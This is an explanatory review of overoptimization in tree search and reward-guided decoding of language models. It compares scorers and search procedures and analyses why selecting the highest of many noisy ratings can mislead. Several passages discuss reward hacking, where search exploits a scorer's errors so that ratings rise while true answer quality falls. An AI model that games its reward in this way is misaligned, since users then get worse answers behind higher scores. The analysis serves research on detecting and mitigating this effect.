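# Overoptimization in tree search and reward-guided decoding of language models

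## How unfinished answers are scored and searched

Developers can steer a language model while it writes an answer by having a second model, the scorer, rate the unfinished text. A search procedure or a token-by-token rule then favours the continuations with the highest ratings. The ratings are a proxy for true quality, such as whether the final answer will be correct or whether a human reader would prefer it. Nobody can measure true quality while the answer is being written. Overoptimization means pursuing higher ratings to the point where they keep rising but true quality stalls or falls. Developers know the problem from training chatbots against learned ratings, and it also arises when ratings steer the writing.

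The language model, or base model, writes in tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given the prompt and everything written so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The software draws one, appends it and repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this loop as standard for current models. The loop never changes earlier tokens, so an early mistake stays in the text and later tokens build on it. A reasoning step is a larger unit, usually one line of working. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) counts any stretch of text that ends with an end-of-step token as a step, while *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) splits solutions to competition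 problems at full stops and line breaks.

The rest of this explanation uses one small problem. A box holds 12 pencils. Maya buys 3 boxes and gives away 7 pencils. How many pencils does she have left? The usual solution is 3 × 12 = 36, then 36 − 7 = 29.

### Three kinds of scorer

A whole-answer reward model gives a finished answer a single numerical rating, *r*. Its labels usually come from people who see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard training rule, given in Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is to raise σ(*r*(preferred) − *r*(rejected)), where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so the absolute level of a rating means little.

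A process reward model (PRM) rates each step of an answer, so its training data needs a label for every step, commonly "correct", "neutral" or "incorrect". Human annotators supplied the early labels, which was slow and expensive. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) lists later projects that used a strong language model such as GPT-4 instead.

A value model predicts, from an unfinished answer, how good the finished one will be. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) trains one with a single label per solution, which records only whether the final answer is correct. The trained model's output serves as a reward for a complete solution and as a value for a partial one. Yu and colleagues built the training sets by sampling 50 solutions per problem for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and 100 per problem for MATH, a harder set of competition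 problems, then checking the final answers against the known ones. Developers can also have the base model generate several completions, called rollouts, from a given step and use the share that end correctly as the label.

The pencil problem shows why the difference between a PRM and a value model matters. Suppose the first step reads "one box, less the 7 pencils, leaves 12 − 7 = 5". A good PRM should score this step highly because it is sound (5 + 24 = 29). But if the base model usually continues with 5 × 3 = 15, a good value model should score the same step low. Lambert notes more generally that step labels record whether a step is correct, which may not show whether the solution is on the right path. "Value" also has two meanings. Cinquin and colleagues define it by whether *any* continuation reaches a correct answer, so the odd first step has full value. A value estimated from rollouts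 instead reflects what the base model will probably do next.

Papers use the terms "PRM" and "value model" loosely. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, call their scorer a PRM but trained it on rollouts, which makes it a value model in the sense given above. Yu and colleagues' PRM also learned from step labels that came from rollouts. Lambert would keep the name PRM wherever the training uses a label per step. The meaning of a rating depends on the labels used to train the scorer, so it helps to check those labels before comparing two papers.

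### One problem, five procedures

Best-of-*n* is the simplest way to use a scorer. The base model independently writes *n* complete answers before the scorer rates any of them, and the software returns the one with the highest rating. With *n* = 4, the answers to the pencil problem might be 29, 29, 15 and 8. If the scorer rates steps, someone has to choose how to combine the ratings. In Cinquin and colleagues' tests on 23 mathematics benchmarks, using the last, lowest or average step rating, or the product of all the step ratings, gave nearly the same accuracy (72.0% to 72.7%), while the sum and the maximum did clearly worse.

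Step-level beam search consults the scorer after every step. Say the base model writes four first steps: 3 × 12 = 36, 12 − 7 = 5, 12 + 3 = 15 and 3 + 7 = 10. These four are the candidate pool. The scorer rates all of them and the search keeps the best two, so the beam width is 2. The base model then writes two continuations of each survivor, which gives a new pool of four, and the cycle repeats until the answers are complete. A step that drops out never comes back. (Snell and colleagues use "beam width" for the number of continuations per survivor, which is a different quantity.)

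In lookahead search, the base model continues from a step for up to *k* further steps, always taking its most probable token. The scorer then rates this longer text, and that rating is used for the original step. With *k* = 1, the base model might follow the step 12 − 7 = 5 with 5 × 3 = 15, and the rating of 12 − 7 = 5 should then drop. Beam search is lookahead search with *k* = 0.

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) can return to a branch it has neglected. It repeats four phases: select a promising point in the tree of partial answers, expand it with new steps, simulate by letting the base model finish the answer, and pass the resulting rating back up the path, updating the average of every step on the way. The selection rule in Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning*, picks the step *a* from position *s* with the largest value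 of

Q(s, a) + c √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

where Q is the step's average rating so far, N(s) counts visits to the position, N(s, a) counts the times the search has taken that step, and *c* sets the taste for exploration. Suppose that after ten visits 3 × 12 = 36 has an average of 0.8 over eight tries and 12 − 7 = 5 has 0.5 over two. With *c* = 1 the totals are about 1.34 and 1.57, so the next visit goes to the weaker-looking step because the search knows less about it. Cinquin and colleagues' version consults the scorer only on finished answers. Others, which Wu describes, also use step ratings to choose and expand branches.

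Reward-guided decoding, as the term is used here, works on single tokens, though Wu also applies it to step-level search. After "3 × 12 =", the base model's most likely next tokens might be 36, 35 and 15. The scorer rates the text with each candidate added, and the decoding rule combines that rating with the base model's probability for the candidate. A guidance weight sets how much the rating counts. Wu's examples include systems that keep text free of toxic language or control its sentiment. Rating each candidate separately at every token is slow, but some later scorers rate all candidates in a single pass.

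If every solution to the pencil problem takes two steps, the work compares as follows.

| Procedure | Settings | Steps written | Ratings | What the scorer rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-*n* | *n* = 4 | 8 | 4 | finished answers |
| Step-level beam search | pool of 4, width 2 | 8 | 8 | every candidate, after each step |
| Lookahead | the same, *k* = 1 | 12 | 8 | candidates extended by one step |
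| MCTS | 4 visits, one new step each | 8 at most | 4 | finished rollouts |
| Reward-guided decoding | 20 tokens, 10 candidates each | 2 | 200 | the text with each candidate token |

Papers measure budgets differently, which can reverse a comparison. Snell and colleagues count the size of the pool, so the beam search in the table has a budget of 4, the same as best-of-4. Lookahead's budget is the pool size times (*k* + 1), which is 8 here. Yu and colleagues count the complete answers produced, so the same beam search has a budget of 2. In one of their main experiments, the pool holds eight candidates for every path kept, so at a "sample size" of 32, beam search writes 256 candidates per step while plain repeated sampling writes 32. Their count favors beam search, and a crossover point on their axis does not carry over to Snell and colleagues'.

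### Three findings that look alike

Papers on search report three different disappointments, often under the one word "overoptimization".

In overoptimization proper, the rating rises while true quality falls. Showing this requires plotting both the scorer's rating and an independent measure of quality from the same runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) did so with a synthetic set-up in which a "gold" reward model took the place of human judges. The experimenters trained smaller scorers on data labelled by the gold model, then optimized against those scorers, by best-of-*n* and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that optimizing a fixed scorer almost always improves its own rating but may not improve true quality. Lambert separates this from overfitting, where a model does worse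 on new examples of the same task. In overoptimization, the model does get better at what the scorer rewards, but the scorer rewards the wrong thing.

How general is the decline? *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites work by Khalaf and colleagues as showing that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of best-of-*n*-like methods. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a more careful account of the same work, with several possible shapes under stated conditions, among them steady improvement and a fall followed by recovery. A one-line example supports the careful account. If the scorer's rating is the true quality plus a constant, every rating is wrong, yet the ranking is perfect and best-of-*n* picks exactly the answer it should. Harm comes from errors that differ between answers, above all errors that favour the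 kind of text a search tends to find. (Random errors do some damage too, since the highest of many noisy ratings is likely to be an overestimate.)

Accuracy that falls as the budget grows is a separate observation, and measuring it requires only the share of problems answered correctly at each budget. Snell and colleagues sorted 500 MATH problems into five levels by how often their base model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, solved each one unaided. On the two easiest levels, beam search lost accuracy as the budget grew from 4 to 256, while best-of-*n* did not. They suspect that beam search exploited the scorer, and they show samples in which search produced repetitive filler steps or solutions only one or two steps long. These samples are good circumstantial evidence, but the accuracy curve alone would also fit other causes, such as a beam that fills up with near-copies of one wrong solution.

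In the mildest case, accuracy still rises with more computation but more slowly than a simpler method's, which is visible only when both methods are compared at the same budgets. Over all problems together, Snell and colleagues found beam search well ahead of best-of-*n* at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew and often became a deficit. Extra computation still helps in this case, though it would help more if spent on independent answers. If accuracy drops, the remedy is instead to stop searching sooner.

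Yu and colleagues report a crossover of this sort, but in coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among those produced. On GSM8K, PRM-guided beam search was more than 20% ahead of repeated sampling at one answer per problem, fell behind at 16 answers and was about 5% behind at 32. Coverage can be much higher than the accuracy of the one chosen answer. If four attempts at the pencil problem give 15, 15, 15 and 29, coverage counts the problem as solved, but a majority vote returns 15, and a scorer might too. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 MATH problems. From 100 to 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best accuracy from voting or a reward model rose from 40.50% to 41.41%.

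Drawing more independent samples never lowers coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer, because an extra answer can't remove a correct one. Accuracy also depends on picking a correct answer, and the problems that extra samples newly solve are those where correct answers are rarest. When Brown and colleagues read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems by hand, over 90% had sound reasoning, which a better scorer could have used to identify them. Cinquin and colleagues found the same gap between coverage and accuracy on a small scale. At least one of eight answers was correct 79.8% of the time, while the best scorer-based choice was correct 72.7% of the time.

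A search with lower coverage than repeated sampling may still give its user a better single answer, because a correct answer among many samples is useful only if something can identify it. For formal proofs and some programming tasks, a proof checker or test suite can do this, so coverage closely reflects how often the user gets a correct answer.

### Where such search is in use

Many recent models reason at length without an external search. DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model from 2025, is typical. According to Wu's account, its developers rewarded long chains of reasoning during training using fixed rules, rather than a learned scorer, to check whether the answer was correct and in the required format. Search is still used alongside such models. Wei and colleagues catalogue MCTS systems for mathematics, software engineering, agents that act in interactive environments, question answering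 over retrieved documents, and problems that mix text with images. Other systems in their survey run the search in advance and train a model on the solutions it finds, so the trained model can pick up the scorer's mistakes. The survey covers published research, so it is a poor guide to how often commercial products search while answering.

Beam search is also still used as a baseline. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) compares its own procedure with two beam searches, one that ranks unfinished answers by their accumulated step ratings and one that ranks them by a longer-range estimate. A drawback of both is that they need scorers for intermediate steps, which *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes are difficult to train and may need many passes per answer, while a whole-answer reward model needs one.

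## Why the highest of many noisy scores is often wrong

Best-of-*n*, step-level beam search and MCTS all at some point take the highest of several ratings, and the highest of several noisy ratings is too high on average. Suppose two answers to the pencil problem both deserve a rating of 0.6, and the scorer's error on each is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.1 and +0.1. Each rating is right on average, but the higher of the two averages about 0.63. With ten such answers, the highest averages about 0.68. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this with the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's worth. The effect also occurs outside language. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as the number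 of candidates grows, selection increasingly favours those with over-optimistic scores.

An inflated winning score doesn't by itself mean that the wrong candidate won. In the example, both answers had a true score of 0.6, so neither was a worse choice.

### The older result in reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error, found this problem decades ago. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation and revises the estimate using the highest estimated value in the situation that follows. They showed that errors push these revisions upward even when the errors average zero. If *n* actions are equally good and each estimate is off by a random amount between −ε and +ε, the highest estimate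 exceeds the true value by ε(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) on average. The pencil figures above come from this formula. The excess is largest when all actions are equally good and disappears when the best action's true value exceeds the next best by more than 2ε.

In Q-learning, this excess is harmful because each inflated value feeds into the estimate for the situation before it, so errors build up. In some of Thrun and Schwartz's robot simulations, learned values overshot their targets by 10 or more, although the largest possible reward was 1. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found the same inflation in a neural network that played Atari games. The network played several games much better when they used one set of weights to choose an action and another to estimate its value.

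A search that runs while a language model generates text doesn't train on its own ratings, so it lacks this feedback loop. Showing that noise harms such a search requires showing that it makes wrong candidates win too often.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, try to show this for step-level beam search. They look at a single selection among *n* candidates and write each candidate's rating as its true quality plus an error. The errors are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread *s*. One candidate is correct. The others are wrong and all have the same true quality, which is *D* lower than the correct candidate's.

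The correct candidate gets one draw of the error, so its expected rating equals its true quality. The wrong candidates get *n* − 1 draws between them, and the luckiest draw is usually well above zero. In a large pool it averages about

s √(2 log(n − 1))

where log is the natural logarithm. When this bonus equals *D*, the best wrong candidate has caught up with the correct one. Solving for *n* gives the largest pool at which Dalal and colleagues expect search to help:

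n̂ = 1 + exp(D² / 2s²)

The outcome depends on *D*/*s*, the scorer's signal-to-noise ratio. This ratio corresponds to how often the scorer rates the correct candidate above a wrong one when it compares one of each. The last column of the table below follows the paper's experiments, in which each of *k* surviving paths gets *k* continuations. The pool then has *k*² candidates, so the widest useful beam is √n̂ rounded down.

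| *D*/*s* | Correct candidate beats one wrong candidate | Largest useful pool | Widest useful beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 92% | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 95% | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 98% | 91 | 9 |

Because the ratio *D*/*s* is squared inside an exponential, a modest improvement in the scorer greatly increases the pool. Cutting the spread by 22% raises *D*/*s* from 2.33 to 3 and the pool from 16 to 91. Dalal and colleagues therefore advise developers to improve the scorer before increasing the width.

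For 15 wrong candidates, the square-root expression gives a bonus of 2.33*s*, but the exact average is about 1.74*s*. With exact averages, *D*/*s* = 2.33 would allow a pool of roughly 60 instead of 16. The paper also gives a closer approximation of the bonus, but uses the rough one to calculate n̂.

Dalal and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the chance that some wrong candidate outscores the correct one. They use Cantelli's inequality, which needs only the average and variance of the difference between the two ratings. The limit is loose. With *D* = 3*s* and 16 candidates, it is 57%, while the exact chance is about 13%.

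### The experiment with two scorers

To test the theory, Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on MR-BEN, a set of 5,975 questions in ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. They used three open base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and beam widths from 1 to 4, so the largest pool held 16 candidates. At width 1, the model writes one answer without any selection.

The search rated steps in one of two ways. The first was perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the base model and so needs no extra training; the search favoured text with low perplexity. The second was Math-Shepherd, a PRM that estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over subjects and three runs.

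| Base model | Scorer | Width 1 | Width 2 | Width 3 | Width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | perplexity | 71.3 | 71.1 | 71.2 | 71.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity | 59.7 | 58.4 | 58.5 | 54.3 |
| Mistral-7B | perplexity | 42.4 | 42.0 | 41.0 | 38.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PRM | 71.7 | 73.8 | 73.9 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PRM | 59.2 | 63.4 | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | PRM | 42.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 51.2 |

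With perplexity as the guide, increasing the width from 1 to 4 lowered Llama's score by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9, and did not improve Qwen's. With the PRM as the guide, the same increase raised all three scores, by 3.4 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Llama and 8.9 for Mistral.

The gains are somewhat firmer than the losses. Llama's standard error under perplexity was 1.3 points at width 1 and 3.4 at width 4, so its loss is only about one and a half times the combined error, if the two measurements are independent. The PRM gains are about twice theirs. (The quoted errors include differences between subjects, which both widths share, so a paired comparison might be sharper in both cases.)

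Dalal and colleagues conclude that the widest useful beam is 1 for perplexity and at least 4 for the PRM, as the theory predicts. But they inferred these widths from the accuracy figures without measuring *D* or *s*, and any theory in which a better scorer supports a wider search would fit those figures equally well. By their formula, a useful width of 4 requires the PRM to rate a correct step above a wrong one in 95% of pairs, which someone could check on labelled steps.

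The experiments also did not find a width at which the PRM starts to hurt accuracy. All three models did best at the largest width tried, and width 4 took about a week of GPU time for one subject and one run. The central prediction, that a decent scorer has a finite width beyond which accuracy drops, is untested.

### Equal noise cannot make selection worse than chance

The formula compares the average rating of the best wrong candidate with that of the correct one. A user cares instead about how often the selected candidate is correct and how often it would have been correct without selection. Both rates follow from the model's assumptions.

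Exactly one of the *n* candidates in the pool is correct, so a random draw is correct with probability 1/*n*. If *D* were zero, all the ratings would follow the same distribution, and each candidate would come top with probability 1/*n*. Adding *D* to the correct candidate's rating can only raise its chance of coming top. So at every pool size, the top-rated candidate is correct at least as often as a random draw. This holds for any error distribution, Gaussian or not, that is the same for every candidate.

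With two candidates and *D* = *s*, the top-rated one is correct 76% of the time, against 50% for a random draw. With *D* = 2*s* and eight candidates, just inside the formula's limit, the figures are 71% and 12.5%. With the same *D* and 64 candidates, more than seven times the limit, they are 38% and under 2%. The correct candidate becomes harder to find as wrong ones are added, but picking the top-rated one is still far better than guessing.

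Assuming a single correct candidate also implies that the base model's success rate is 1/*n*, which falls as the pool grows. In practice, a base model that gets half its steps right still gets about half right however many it writes. If half of the candidates are correct and *D* = *s*, the top-rated candidate is correct 63% of the time in a pool of 2, 74% in a pool of 4 and 86% in a pool of 16, yet the formula puts the largest useful pool for this scorer at 2.6.

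Dalal and colleagues describe their limit inconsistently. In a remark on the proof, they call it a lower bound on the safe width, which follows from their model and means that wider search may still help. Elsewhere they write that widening past the limit degrades performance, which does not follow from the model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made a version of this point earlier. If a rating is true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, and true reward is normally distributed, then expected true reward rises linearly with the rating. In the experiments true reward fell, so the researchers inferred that either the noise had a different distribution or there was some other kind of error. Dalal and colleagues cite the same falls as consistent with their own mechanism.

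*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tested what happens when a scorer's mistakes have nothing to do with the text. A grader picked one of 32 sampled answers to each GSM8K problem, and the experimenters flipped a share of its verdicts at random. Accuracy was 77.2% with a perfect grader, 53.1% with 10% of verdicts flipped, 28.7% with 30% and 21.1% with 50%. At 50%, the verdicts carry no information, and accuracy was statistically the same as without selection, so random errors erased the gains but did not push accuracy below that level.

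### What a real fall requires

As the pool grows, the winning rating moves towards the top of the scorer's range. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that the accuracy of choosing the top-rated candidate then tends towards the share of correct candidates among those with the very highest ratings. Accuracy in large pools therefore depends on how often the scorer gives those ratings to incorrect candidates. When the noise is Gaussian and the same for every candidate, a very high rating is very strong evidence that a candidate is correct, so accuracy tends to 100%.

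The result is different when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning mostly small but occasionally enormous. The highest rating in a big pool then usually goes to a candidate with an enormous error, whether or not the candidate is good. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a lighter tail, the average quality of candidates above a rating threshold returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises. Average quality can therefore rise, peak and fall back to where it started, but no further. Kwa and colleagues also sampled ratings from existing reward models. The ratings that one of these models, Starling 7B, gave to 16,000 texts written by a chat model looked roughly normal, which is some evidence against heavy tails. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice.

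A search does worse than a single sample only if rating errors differ systematically between kinds of candidate. Noisier ratings for wrong candidates are enough. Suppose again that half the candidates are correct and *D* = *s*, but the ratings of wrong candidates spread three times as widely as those of correct ones. A single sample is correct 50% of the time. The highest-rated candidate is correct 56% of the time in a pool of 2, 49% in a pool of 4, and 18% in a pool of 16, because almost all the extreme ratings belong to wrong candidates.

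Several of the same researchers had focused on unequal noise in an earlier paper, *Improve Agents without Retraining* (Hallak, Dalal and colleagues, 2021). They let trained Atari-playing programs search a few moves ahead, with perfect knowledge of what each move would lead to. Scores often dropped, in some games to the level of random play. The programs' value estimates were most accurate for situations that arose in their usual play, and search led them to consider others. In the game Frostbite, a standard measure of estimation error was twice as large for moves that the program would not normally make. Hallak and colleagues calculated how much this extra noise inflated the maximum and subtracted that amount from the estimates for the unusual branches. Scores then rose steadily with search depth, more than doubling in several games.

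In their 2026 paper, Dalal and colleagues drop the inequality and attribute the bias to the contrast between selecting and not selecting, not to any asymmetry in noise. But the asymmetry was what could make search worse than no search.

Its absence also undermines the remedy they propose for language models, estimating *s* from the spread of ratings in each pool and subtracting the resulting bias from the highest rating. They leave the test to future work. Subtracting the same amount from every rating would not change the ranking, and subtracting it only from the highest may put the runner-up first, even though the runner-up is less likely to be correct under equal noise. The Atari correction worked because it differed between branches. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) likewise subtracts a separate uncertainty estimate from each answer's rating, and reports that best-of-*n* then keeps improving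 where the uncorrected version improves and then declines.

A reward model normally gives the same text the same rating every time, so its error is a property of the text. It will therefore tend to make similar errors on candidates with the same mistake. Dalal and colleagues argue that the errors of language-model scorers are independent because each candidate is sampled and rated separately, but separate ratings do not remove an error that comes from the text. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to 500 MATH problems were each accepted as correct by at least six of eight language models acting as judges.

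Perplexity has a bias of this kind because it favours steps to which the base model assigns high probability, including fluent steps that are wrong. Dalal and colleagues mention this possibility, though their experiment didn't isolate it. The bias seems the most likely cause of the losses for Llama and Mistral, but beam search can also lose accuracy by permanently discarding a correct path.

Two synthetic tests show how much patterns in a scorer's errors matter. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) derives that if ratings are Gaussian and have correlation ρ with true quality, selecting by them achieves a fraction ρ of a perfect scorer's gain. In its test, a scorer with a measured correlation of about 0.50 achieved only about 0.32 of that gain at 4,096 candidates, because its errors had a pattern that selection could exploit. Khalaf and colleagues built a scorer that matched true quality except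 among its highest-rated answers, where they reversed the relationship. The true quality of the answers chosen by best-of-*n* then rose and fell as *n* increased. With the reversal confined to the top 5% of 60,000 answers, a tuned rule that sometimes passed over the top-rated answer beat plain best-of-*n* by 10% from about 50 samples onwards.

### Choosing a width in practice

Dalal and colleagues suggest looking at score margins, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. They logged 2,770 selections by Mistral on the high-school biology questions, with perplexity as the scorer. In 44.3% of them, the two highest scores differed by less than 0.1. In one case, the correct path lost to a wrong one by 0.009. Margins this thin suggest that the scorer can't distinguish the leading candidates.

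The margin has several weaknesses as a warning sign, though. The threshold of 0.1 applies to log-perplexity and does not carry over to a PRM, whose ratings run from 0 to 1. If the top two candidates are both correct, a small margin between them is harmless. With a beam of width 4, the margin that decides which paths survive is between the fourth and fifth rather than between the top two. And a scorer that strongly and consistently prefers a bad kind of step will produce wide margins, which give no warning.

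The same case study includes 25 questions that the single sample got right and the width-4 search got wrong. The search's answer had lower perplexity in all 25. This is weak evidence about the cause of the errors, because a search for low perplexity will usually find an answer with lower perplexity than a single sample, whether or not that answer is right.

They also suggest a pilot run that compares width 2 with width 1 on a small validation set. The set can't be very small, because at accuracies near 60%, the difference between two independent measurements on 500 problems has a standard error of about 3 points, as large as some of the gains in question.

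With labelled problems, a developer can also estimate the signal-to-noise ratio from the ratings of correct and incorrect answers. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) divides the average difference between the two ratings by a measure of how much that difference varies. In one comparison, a language model that gave marks out of five failed to separate a correct attempt from an incorrect one in 88 of 100 runs. Averaging over the probabilities it assigned to each mark put the correct attempt ahead in 69 runs, and a 20-point scale did so in 77. Under equal Gaussian noise, 77% corresponds to a *D*/*s* of about 1. For such a scorer, Dalal and colleagues' formula would stop at a pool of two or three, which is much too early if the noise really is equal, as shown above.

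Instead of using the formula, Iyengar's method, SPLIT, fits a model of the scorer's mistakes to a labelled pilot, typically with 8 to 64 samples per task. On new tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best allocation in hindsight, while every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. But at predicting the accuracy of choosing the top-rated answer, it did no better than a simple curve fitted to the pilot results. The tests covered independent answers, not beams.

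Khalaf and colleagues use labelled samples to find the best *n* for best-of-*n*. They rely on a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or has a single turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad. For example, if a scorer's answers are correct only when their ratings fall between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, best-of-*n* is correct about 40% of the time with one sample, 61% with three, 7% with 30 and 63% with 1,000. The theorem needs a further condition on how quality varies with the rating, and a developer can't assume that a real scorer meets it. A pilot therefore has to include the pool size the developer means to use.

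## How beam search discards correct paths

Step-level beam search selects after every step and cannot reverse a selection, whereas best-of-*n* selects only once, when every answer is complete. Suppose the base model writes the same four first steps for the pencil problem as before, and the scorer gives 0.85 to 12 − 7 = 5, 0.82 to 12 + 3 = 15, 0.80 to 3 × 12 = 36 and 0.30 to 3 + 7 = 10. With a beam width of 2, the search drops 3 × 12 = 36, the start of the usual solution, by 0.02. The base model then writes two continuations of each remaining step, perhaps 5 × 3 = 15, 5 + 3 = 8, 15 − 7 = 8 and 15 × 3 = 45. The scorer may rightly rate all four very low, but the search compares them only with each other and keeps the best two. Unlike MCTS, it cannot return to 3 × 12 = 36.

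One surviving partial answer could still have led to the right final answer, since 5 + 24 = 29, but the base model rarely continues that way. Below, "correct path" means a partial answer that can still lead to the right final answer.

A wider beam gives some protection. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, point out that a beam of width *w* loses every correct path only when at least *w* wrong candidates outrank all the correct ones. In the earlier example, where one correct candidate among 64 has a true quality two error-spreads above the rest, the correct candidate ranks first 38% of the time but in the top eight about 79% of the time.

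### Small risks over many selections

If each selection keeps at least one correct path with probability 0.97, a correct path survives 20 selections with probability 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. Raising the per-selection probability to 0.99 increases the chance of survival to 0.82, and reaching 0.90 takes about 0.995 per selection. At 0.97 per selection, the chance of survival falls from 0.74 after 10 selections to 0.40 after 30.

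The multiplication is exact if 0.97 is the chance at each selection for the problem at hand, given that a correct path has survived so far. In practice, a developer would probably measure 0.97 as an average over many problems. Multiplying that average assumes that all problems are equally risky and that surviving one selection gives no information about the next. Real problems differ in risk. If half of them carry no risk and the other half have a chance of 0.94 at each selection, the average at the first selection is still 0.97, but 65% of problems keep a correct path through all 20. When each problem has its own fixed level of risk, differences between problems always make survival higher than the simple product, so 0.54 is too low.

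Joo and Klabjan avoid this difficulty by letting the risk at each selection depend on everything the search has done before. They prove an upper bound on a correct path's chance of survival that is a product of these step-by-step chances. Their model assumes that, within a pool, the random errors in the ratings are independent and normally distributed, with the same spread for every candidate. It also assumes that errors shrink as a solution nears its end, which makes the early selections the riskiest. In this model, generating more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a correct one, but it also gives more wrong ones a chance of a lucky rating, which is the selection bias described above.

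Errors also compound in unguided sampling. If the base model writes a sound step 95% of the time and never recovers from a bad one, a single 20-step answer is right 36% of the time. A beam search with a 0.54 chance of keeping a correct path beats a single sample, but at least one of two independent samples is right 59% of the time, and more samples raise that figure further. A wider beam also raises the 0.97 chance of survival per step, so the comparison at larger budgets depends on how fast that chance rises with beam width.

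Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, derive a more reassuring bound. Their method prunes partway through a step, using the PRM's ratings after the first 32 to 128 tokens. If the best of *N* candidates leads its nearest rival by an expected gap Δ, and the noise has spread σ, the chance of discarding it is at most

(N − 1) exp(−Δ² / 4σ²)

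With 64 candidates and a gap of 6σ, this limit is 0.8%, and a path facing that risk 20 times survives at least 86% of the time. With a gap of 3σ, the limit is above 1, so it guarantees nothing. On three sets of mathematics problems, early pruning matched the accuracy of ordinary beam search while reducing computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9. However, "best" here means the candidate that the PRM would rate highest once the step is finished, so the result shows that the PRM's early ratings agree with its later ones, and both could be wrong.

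Beam search can reject the good branch even when it rates branches with exact values. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples.

### Search against repeated sampling

Yu, Li and Wang's paper on scaling flaws is the most direct test of whether beam search keeps its lead as the budget grows. They fine-tuned two open base models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B, on the training problems of GSM8K and MATH. They guided the search with either a value model or a PRM, each built from the corresponding base model. In the main comparison, the pool held eight candidates per path kept, and the beam width grew from 1 to 32. They ran each experiment three times and reported average coverage.

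On GSM8K, PRM-guided search started ahead of repeated sampling but fell behind at 16 answers. On MATH, search guided by the value model lost its lead at only four answers. The next table splits DeepSeekMath's MATH results by difficulty, from Level 1 (easiest) to Level 5. Each figure is the coverage of beam search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. The last two rows come from runs in which Yu and colleagues left the tested level out of the training data.

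| Problems tested | Value model, 1 answer | Value model, 32 answers | PRM, 1 answer | PRM, 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, left out | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, left out | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

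In every row, search leads at one answer and trails at 32. Search with the value model goes from 7.0 points ahead to 23.9 behind on Level 5, and search with the PRM goes from 13.5 points ahead to 43.8 behind on Level 4. The value model's deficit at 32 answers grows steadily with difficulty, while the PRM's is largest at Level 4. This is hard to reconcile with the usual argument for search, which is that it should help most where correct answers are rare.

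Yu and colleagues also conclude that the flaw is worse out of distribution. The evidence is much stronger for the value model, whose deficit at 32 answers grew by 6.5 points on Level 4 and 8.9 on Level 5 when the training data left out those levels. The PRM's deficit grew by 2.3 and 1.3 points. The test set has 500 problems, about 100 per level, so the PRM's changes amount to a few problems. The base model was also trained without the missing level, so these runs changed the candidates as well as the ratings.

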